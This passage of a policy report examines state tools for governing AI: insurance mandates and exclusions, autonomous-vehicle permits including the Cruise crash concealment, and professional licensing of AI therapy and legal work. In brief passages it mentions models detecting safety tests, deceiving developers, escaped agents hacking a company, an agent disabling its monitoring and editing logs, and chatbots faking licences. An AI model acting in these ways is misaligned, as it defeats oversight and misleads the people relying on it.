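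California's $5 million insurance requirement makes it more likely that an injured person gets paid. It probably also keeps companies with neither money nor a backer off the road. No published study appears to have shown that it reduced crashes, and one would be hard to do because California introduced permits and crash reporting at the same time. The amount is also trivial for a company owned by Alphabet or Amazon.

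A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the rule's limits. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million, well above the required amount. The state's motor vehicle department, rather than an insurer, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

Insurers seem able to measure the risk of driverless cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, treat vehicles as the easier case because crashes are public and frequent enough to build a record. The Waymo figures don't show that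 insurance made the cars safer, though, and a manufacturer that proves it can pay claims from its own funds may never deal with an outside insurer.

The option to self-insure would matter even more in a rule for AI developers. A delivery-robot start-up would have to find an insurer and answer its questions, but one of the largest AI developers could self-insure by sending the state its financial statements.

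### Insurers pull back from AI

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three AI exclusions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The standard definition covers any machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content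 or responses, including code. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a warehouse robot that turns spoken orders into software commands.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It removes cover for using or developing AI, and for failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

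Regulators have rarely rejected AI exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, covers policy forms filed between January and 21 April. Regulators had approved over 41 percent of the generative-AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent, and many of the others were presumably still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* covers different filings and gives an approval rate above 80 percent for requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. When regulators did reject an exclusion, they objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws, or clauses freeing the insurer from defending its customer in court.

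Insurers often get exclusions approved to keep in reserve, so a filing doesn't mean the exclusion is in use. Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Industry leaders disagree about them. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers exclude AI broadly (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Chubb's chief executive thinks insurers can handle AI liability as they have handled earlier emerging risks, although Chubb has itself sought exclusions (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

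Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla sell separate AI policies to fill the gap. According to PYMNTS, these policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. A $50 million policy would pay for five injuries as costly as the pharmacy customer's, but it would be of little use to a frontier developer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face.

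Exclusions may make some companies more careful, because a hospital that has to pay for its software's mistakes has reason to check the software. A small clinic with few assets might instead go bankrupt and leave injured patients without compensation. In the routine review of policy wording, a commissioner could refuse blanket exclusions but accept ones that restore cover for companies that disclose their AI systems and let the insurer audit them. This would act as a modest safety rule without requiring a new statute. Analysts quoted by Big “I” expect insurers to offer such terms anyway.

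### Do insurers reduce harm?

The argument for relying on insurers is that they have better information than officials and more reason to use it, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, observes that government regulators generally have no informational advantage and aren't paid for performance.

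Trout gives several historical examples of insurers reducing risk. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick. In the 1910s, American workers' compensation laws, mostly passed by states, made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit. Workers' compensation is still probably the best precedent for a state that wants to reduce accidents through insurance.

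Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think such successes are less common than enthusiasts suppose. Insurance makes people less careful, and they think most of insurers' safety measures, such as deductibles, only partly offset that effect. Insurance would count as a form of regulation only if it reduced losses below what they would be if nobody were insured. Trout also reports their argument that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival can win those customers with a lower premium.

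Both sides agree that specialised insurers can do better. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, and inspects power plants regularly. It adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its record is discouraging. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in the hope that insurers would spread good security practices by offering discounts. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers instead relied mainly on questionnaires, which a company could answer truthfully while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, as in the last row of the robot table. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise, and they doubled or tripled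 many customers' premiums.

Trout notes that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays for lawsuits, but the company learns less from the attack and remains open to another of the same kind.

Trout is more hopeful about the market as a whole. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 percent of premiums. This shows they charged enough, but an insurer can profit from a risk without reducing it. Trout's more relevant observation is that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have settled on a few required controls, such as a second login step.

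AI could be easier to assess than computer networks in one respect, because an insurer can cheaply test a working model for faults by attacking it before anyone gets hurt. But a clean result may mean little if the model detected the test. There is also less agreement about which AI safeguards work. An insurer can require a login step because it knows what that step prevents, but nobody has an equally dependable way to stop a model from deceiving its developer.

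Liability insurers also have little reason to prevent a harm unless the companies they insure could be held liable for it. A comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) disputes that insurance without liability will make companies bear the costs they cause. The company that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked in July 2026 had only a weak negligence claim, so a liability insurer would have had little to lose from the escape. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

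### Correlated and unprecedented losses

An insurer relies on its customers' losses being mostly independent. It might cover 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 companies will file claims in a typical year, and more than 140 almost never will. Premiums of $125 million and a small reserve will cover the claims in nearly any year.

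Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, with a 1 percent chance each year that a fault in it harms them all. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but it comes as $10 billion at once, about once a century. Paying for that would take 80 years of premiums. Insurers usually avoid such losses by covering customers in different regions and industries, but this doesn't help if customers everywhere depend on the same few developers.

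Unprecedented losses pose a different problem because insurers can't estimate the average loss. Five years without an AI catastrophe are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly probability anywhere from zero to about 45 percent. The expected loss on a $2 billion policy could therefore be anywhere from nothing to $900 million a year. Insurers respond to this kind of uncertainty by charging high premiums or refusing coverage. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Probably none would offer much more than $500 million. Typical cyber insurance premiums are at most half a percent of the limit.

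Insurers have sometimes estimated risks reasonably well with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. AI risks may be harder to estimate, because a developer may replace its best model several times a year, while a reactor runs for decades on much the same design.

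### Pools and state backstops

If no single insurer will take on a risk, a state can help create a pool. In a mutual, the companies that need cover own the insurer and share each other's losses, which gives each of them a reason to complain about a reckless competitor. In a joint underwriting association, the state brings ordinary insurers together, requiring them to join if necessary, to offer cover that the market doesn't. The nuclear industry uses both.

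Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion in coverage for specified catastrophes that the insurer could not exclude. Developers could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers. Trout would prefer that they form a mutual insurer, which could borrow engineers from its members. Otherwise, they would face a joint underwriting association. A single insurer would probably cover all of them, so it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for.

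Such a policy would add little to what victims of a catastrophe receive. A developer with $100 billion can already pay $2 billion, and even the full $100 billion would cover only 1% of $10 trillion in harm. The more important effect would be on inspection, because an insurer could require access to the laboratory as a condition of cover and examine models that no customer or state official has seen.

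It is less certain how closely the insurer would look. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, its expected loss on a $2 billion policy is only $2 million a year, enough to pay for a handful of good engineers. It might spend more, since one claim could ruin it, but it would still have no financial reason to care about the $9.998 trillion in damage above the policy limit.

A state could also promise to pay losses above a set amount. Congress created a similar backstop for terrorism after insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks and then limited or withdrew their cover. Florida has a fund that reimburses insurers after severe hurricanes. A backstop makes insurers more willing to sell policies, but the losses remain just as correlated and taxpayers bear more of them. If the state charges too little for its promise, developers and insurers have less reason to be careful.

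California's 2019 wildfire fund partly deals with this by giving electricity companies better terms if they hold a safety certificate from the state. An AI fund could similarly require a developer to limit what its internal AI agents can do without human approval. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether Californians should pay for harm in Ohio.

If a state requires insurance that nobody will sell, it effectively bans the activity. If California required AI developers to carry $2 billion policies next year, they might have to stop work or leave, so the legislature would need to set up an insurance pool before the requirement took effect.

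## Permits for autonomous vehicles

A permit requirement lets a state decide whether an activity may begin, and the state can revoke a permit without waiting for a lawsuit. States have used this power over AI longest with self-driving cars. Nevada passed a law on them in 2011, and California has required permits for testing them since 2014. A driverless taxi chooses its route, brakes for pedestrians and makes way for ambulances with nobody at the wheel, so its operating permit is in effect a licence for an AI system to act on its own.

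### Federal vehicles, state roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets standards for how manufacturers build vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and the agency doesn't approve models before sale. It investigates defects and can order recalls, which for a driverless car often means a software update. States handle registration, licensing and traffic law.

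This division is harder to apply when software does the driving. The software is part of the vehicle, which NHTSA regulates, but it also does the job of the driver, whom the state regulates. Federal standards still largely assume a human driver, so a company that leaves out the steering wheel may need an exemption. Amazon's Zoox got one in the summer of 2026. Bode reported in Techdirt in September that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. No federal standard yet sets how well the software must drive. For now the states decide that, and their approaches vary widely.

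### California's stages

California has one of the most demanding permit systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, and the separate California Public Utilities Commission controls passenger service. An ordinary-sized driverless taxi goes through four stages.

| Stage | What the company must show | How long the permit lasts | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials in controlled conditions, trained test drivers, a safety case | Two years, renewable | No |
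| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver, a remote link to the car, a plan for emergency crews | Two years, renewable | No |
| Deployment | 50,000 driverless miles, crash and braking data, a safety case | No expiry | Only with the commission's approval |
| Passenger service | A DMV permit, a carrier permit, plans for passenger safety | Carrier permit renewed every three years | Yes, once the commission authorises deployment |

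A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its planned use. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company's safety case must cover "artificial intelligence safety", cybersecurity and safe operation. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company signs its application under penalty of perjury, and the DMV must then be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

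Much of the rest of California's permit rules covers what happens when the software fails. Before driverless testing, a company must certify that remote staff will answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and can stop the car or have it moved. It must also publish instructions telling emergency crews how to approach the car, cut its power and get passengers out. Driverless trucks, which California banned until April, must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage instead of the usual 50,000.

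The deployment permit covers particular roads, speeds, hours and weather. A company that wants to enter a new area, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, must apply again and test for another 25,000 miles. The list of changes that need approval doesn't include ordinary updates to the driving software, so a company can apparently replace much of the software the DMV reviewed without applying again, as long as the car stays within the conditions on its permit.

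The commission has also tended to begin with limited permits. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* shows that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides and received approval in June 2022. The approval covered night rides in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials.

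Waymo's latest expansion needed approval from both agencies. The DMV approved it in 2025, and the commission followed in August 2026 (Maxwell 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The expansion covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border. A second regulator may catch a problem the first missed, but it also adds paperwork that doesn't suit some vehicles. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker 2026), a commissioner's proposed ruling, describes an inspection rule for passenger carriers that covers windscreen wipers, mirrors and the speedometer. Zoox's vehicle has none of these, so the company had to request an exemption from checks on them.

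### Watching the cars after approval

For years, companies testing in California reported "disengagements", the times a test driver or the car switched off the self-driving system. A cautious company could look worse than a reckless one because its drivers took over more often. The 2026 rules replace these reports with reports of system failures that affect driving. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to avoid reporting large numbers of routine, harmless deactivations.

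Companies with California deployment permits now report every quarter how far their cars have driven and how often their driverless cars have become immobilized in traffic. They must also give the state the crash reports they send to NHTSA. If the federal government drops its reporting requirement, California's will continue on the same terms.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance". The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car put people in danger. The DMV can then demand the car's video and sensor data.

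California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules as letting police cite companies for moving violations, but the rules set no fine. A traffic fine would have little effect on Alphabet, which owns Waymo, but repeated notices about the same mistake give the DMV grounds to restrict a permit. From 2028, a California law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

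The DMV can also respond in proportion to the problem by cutting the number of cars, shrinking the area where they operate, limiting their hours, or requiring a human in the vehicle again. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to ask the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The new rules explicitly allow the DMV to order such a cut.

### Texas, Arizona and Ontario

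Texas allowed driverless cars in 2017 without a special permit and barred its cities from regulating them. Since 28 May 2026, however, commercial operators have needed state authorisation, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) lists the conditions, which include insurance, a recording device, a plan for emergency crews and the ability to obey traffic laws. The listed conditions do not include a minimum number of test miles or a safety case.

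Texas's motor vehicle department is also unlikely to act on a complaint unless the car is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury or death, according to the Dallas Express. A car that runs a red light might qualify, but one that blocks a junction for ten minutes probably wouldn't. Waymo has drawn dozens of complaints in Austin about stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*. California would at least collect reports of stalls every quarter.

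In 2015, Arizona used an executive order to invite companies to test autonomous vehicles, and it set few requirements for them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Federal investigators blamed mainly the driver's inattention, but they also listed two contributing causes: Uber's failure to guard against drivers trusting the automation too much, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona's current law still relies largely on companies' written statements that their cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails.

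Canada divides the work much as the United States does, with federal standards for vehicles and provincial control of driving. Ontario began a ten-year pilot in January 2016. Only approved participants could test highly automated vehicles. The province allowed driverless testing from 2019, but required someone to monitor the car from inside or remotely. An end date makes the government re-examine the evidence before continuing a pilot. A California deployment permit, by contrast, stays valid until the DMV acts against it or the company gives it up.

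### What happened to Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the commission's approval, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

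Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet trouble, and had let the video "speak for itself" instead of describing the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

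On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended its own authorisation of Cruise the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, including in Texas and Arizona, where no regulator had ordered it to. It then recalled 950 cars to fix the software, and its chief executive resigned in November.

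The later penalties were small. Cruise paid the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

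GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the suspension was not the only cause. But a company deciding whether to hide a crash would fear losing its permit far more than paying $2.1 million. That fear can also tempt a company to hide bad news. A regulator can counter this by punishing concealment more severely than the failure itself, and California's 2026 rules partly do so. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, but must give 30 days' notice before suspending one for an unreasonable risk that isn't an imminent hazard.

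The DMV also has clearer powers to demand video and data than it had in 2023. Companies must record at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the rule still doesn't cover what happens afterwards, which is when Cruise's taxi dragged the woman.

### The safety record

Waymo's record is much better than Cruise's. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo examined the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They estimated how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance, using police reports and mileage figures from the same areas. They adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove and for minor injuries not reported to the police.

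Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but there were so few of these that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 99 percent. The Swiss Re study of insurance claims, also co-written by Waymo, had similar results.

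Waymo has an interest in these results. Outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports that NHTSA publishes, but they have had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because it depends on estimates of unreported crashes, but errors in those estimates would have to be very large to erase a gap of this size. The results apply to Waymo's software on the roads Waymo has chosen, so a regulator can learn little from them about Tesla or Zoox.

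The 50,000 test miles California requires before deployment are too few to show whether a system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the Waymo comparison had roughly three to four injury crashes per million miles, so they would average fewer than 0.2 over 50,000 miles. A mediocre system would probably finish the test without hurting anyone. Deaths are even rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research institute RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times California's minimum, to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The test miles reveal frequent faults, but the state has to learn about rare ones after approval.

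### The stopped school buses

One such fault appeared in 2025, when Waymo's cars were passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which every state bans. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the software could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it anyway. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

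Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software in all the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. The update may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns, because most of the school bus incidents it had counted came after the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

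A car can therefore crash far less often than a human driver and still repeat a dangerous mistake that few humans make. An average crash rate would not reveal the mistake, especially if no child happened to be crossing. People found it because they were watching for that particular violation. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a software fault may affect every car running the same version.

State regulators can use federal recalls as grounds for their own action. California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. This power clearly applies while the recall repair is unfinished. It applies less clearly if every car has received the repair but the repair didn't work, though the DMV could still act if it found an imminent hazard.

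### Federal attempts to take over

Congress has tried for years to settle who regulates the software. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems but let them keep control of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law. The Senate never passed it. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, as a proposal to speed up deployment through federal safety standards and a stronger NHTSA. Like the FRONTIER Act, the new bill will lapse in January unless enacted first. A narrower bill from July 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*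 (2026).

States could lose some of their authority even if Congress does nothing. Under existing law, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical, except for vehicles the state buys for itself. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If NHTSA adopts these requirements as safety standards, companies could argue that the standards displace parts of California's review of the driving software. Crash reports, traffic rules and the commission's control over paid rides would be harder to challenge on that ground.

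### From cars to general models

A state could try to license general-purpose AI models in the same way, requiring close supervision at first and loosening the conditions as evidence builds up. Some of the conditions would carry over. An employee who approves each of an AI agent's actions does roughly the job of a safety driver, and a regulator could restrict which files the agent may change, much as the DMV restricts which roads a car may use.

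Vehicle permits work partly because the cars need public roads, where the police can stop a car that has no permit. A company that offers an AI model over the internet needs nothing comparable from the state. The state could forbid the company to sell to its residents, and a large company with customers and bank accounts there would probably obey. It would be much harder to stop residents from using a model that anyone can download, or one that a foreign company offers for free.

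Bystanders can also judge how a car is driven. Traffic law defines most of the mistakes, and someone on the sidewalk can see a car pass a stopped school bus. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, the only witness may be the person who believes it. No comparable code defines how a model should answer everything people ask, so even a regulator with a complete record of its conversations would often have to argue about which answers were wrong.

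Regulators can divide autonomous vehicles' crashes by the miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers. They could do something similar for a narrow use of AI. If pharmacists checked 3,000 prescriptions that an AI agent had handled and found no serious errors, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar prescriptions was below about one in 1,000. A general model has no good equivalent of a mile. Ten million conversations about recipes and homework would give regulators almost no evidence of what the model would do if somebody asked it to help make a virus or gave it control of a company's servers. A permit is therefore easier to design for a particular use of a model than for the model itself.

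Regulators have none of these advantages with a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The company decides what counts as a mistake. The Cruise crash injured a woman, a rescue crew saw her under the car, and a second agency had information that the DMV lacked. If an AI agent in a laboratory disabled its own monitoring, the evidence might exist only in the company's logs, and the agent might be able to edit them. A state could require a permit for such work, but it would struggle to enforce the terms without inspectors in the building.

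## Professional licensing

A professional licence permits its holder to do one kind of work, and states have issued such licences for much longer than they have regulated cars. Licensing of doctors became established in the late nineteenth century, in response to what Bressman (2026) describes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* as a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies.

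A licensing statute defines the work that needs a licence, which lawyers call the scope of practice. A pharmacist, for example, may dispense a blood thinner but usually can't decide who should take it. Most statutes also protect titles, so only a licensed person may call herself a psychologist. Anyone who does the work or uses the title without a licence breaks the law, even if nobody gets hurt. A board made up mostly of members of the profession admits applicants and can reprimand licence holders, suspend them or take away their licences. In Canadian provinces, self-governing colleges and law societies do the same job.

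An AI system has no career to lose, so a state has to decide how professional licensing rules apply to AI. The state can forbid AI to do the licensed work, hold a licensed person responsible for what the AI does, or authorise the system itself under conditions.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, and a company that offers a chatbot as a therapist can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments or, with the client's written consent, to transcribe sessions. They may not let it conduct therapy with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

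Nevada's law took effect a month earlier, with fines of up to $15,000 for companies that offer AI as mental health care. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed person is giving the advice, and lets the health boards enforce this. A chatbot in California can still discuss depression as long as it isn't presented as a psychologist. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont along with Illinois and Nevada.

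Kraus (2026) points out in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that neither Illinois nor Nevada gives a chatbot any way to earn a licence. A system that performed well in clinical trials would still be illegal. Kraus also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants Congress to override state bans on AI in particular fields. But the White House framework protects the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and an unlicensed human can't lawfully practise therapy in Illinois either.

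In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the chatbot company in the Garcia case, under a general medical licensing law over a character named Emilie. According to the state's allegations, reported by Michigan Public (2026), an investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty, and the chatbot offered to book an assessment, claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. The statute, as quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone, whereas Garcia could sue only after her son had died.

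The lawsuit did not immediately change how other companies' chatbots behaved. A month later, a reporter tried 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five of the sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

### Advice without a title

Most people who ask AI about their health use general chatbots that don't claim to be doctors. If a man asks one whether he should stop taking his heart medicine and it agrees, he has received medical advice, but no one has misused a title. A company can comply with a title rule by adding "I'm not a doctor" to the same bad answer. Title rules reduce deception about who is speaking but do little about sycophancy.

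Scope-of-practice rules could cover such answers, since many medical statutes define practice broadly enough to include recommending a treatment. States have left medical books alone because a book gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot tailors its answer to one person's symptoms, which makes it more like a consultation. New York's Senate Bill 7263, which Kratsios was criticising, would make operators liable when their chatbots practise certain professions without authorisation. Under strict enforcement, though, people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would lose advice that is often good.

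### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts and bar regulators have mostly let lawyers use AI and punished those who don't check its output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Later that year Colorado suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. He had discovered that the cases in his motion were fake, but he didn't withdraw it and blamed an intern.

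In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to check it for errors, but hadn't read the result before filing it. The same year, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prison case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines were not deterring anyone. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions about AI-invented material, which supports the judge's view.

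These sanctions put the duty on someone who can lose a livelihood, and they don't require a court to understand the model. They work better when others can easily detect the mistake. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check citations and can readily confirm whether a case exists, but no opposing party is there to check when a radiologist approves a wrong reading. The sanctions also don't apply to the developer, who could make the model less likely to invent cases.

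### Do professionals catch AI's errors?

Making a licensed person responsible protects the public only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

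| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This is automation bias, and it can affect diligent readers too, because they tend to start from the suggestion and look for evidence that fits it.

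Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help. Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Those given advice with planted errors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given advice without them.

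Doctors can also rely too little on AI. In an experiment with radiologists, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

The experiments planted far more errors than a good product would make, but people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

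Time pressure also matters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. The doctors were all licensed, but they can't have used much medical judgement in about a second per claim.

A clinic can improve its radiologist's review of AI readings by having her record her own reading before she sees the AI's. It can also add known errors to the queue and measure how many she catches, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A licensing board could make such checks part of the standard of care and treat approving AI readings faster than anyone could review them as misconduct.

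### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can eventually work without a doctor approving each decision. A 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules for a company. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up, in October 2025, and the company began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

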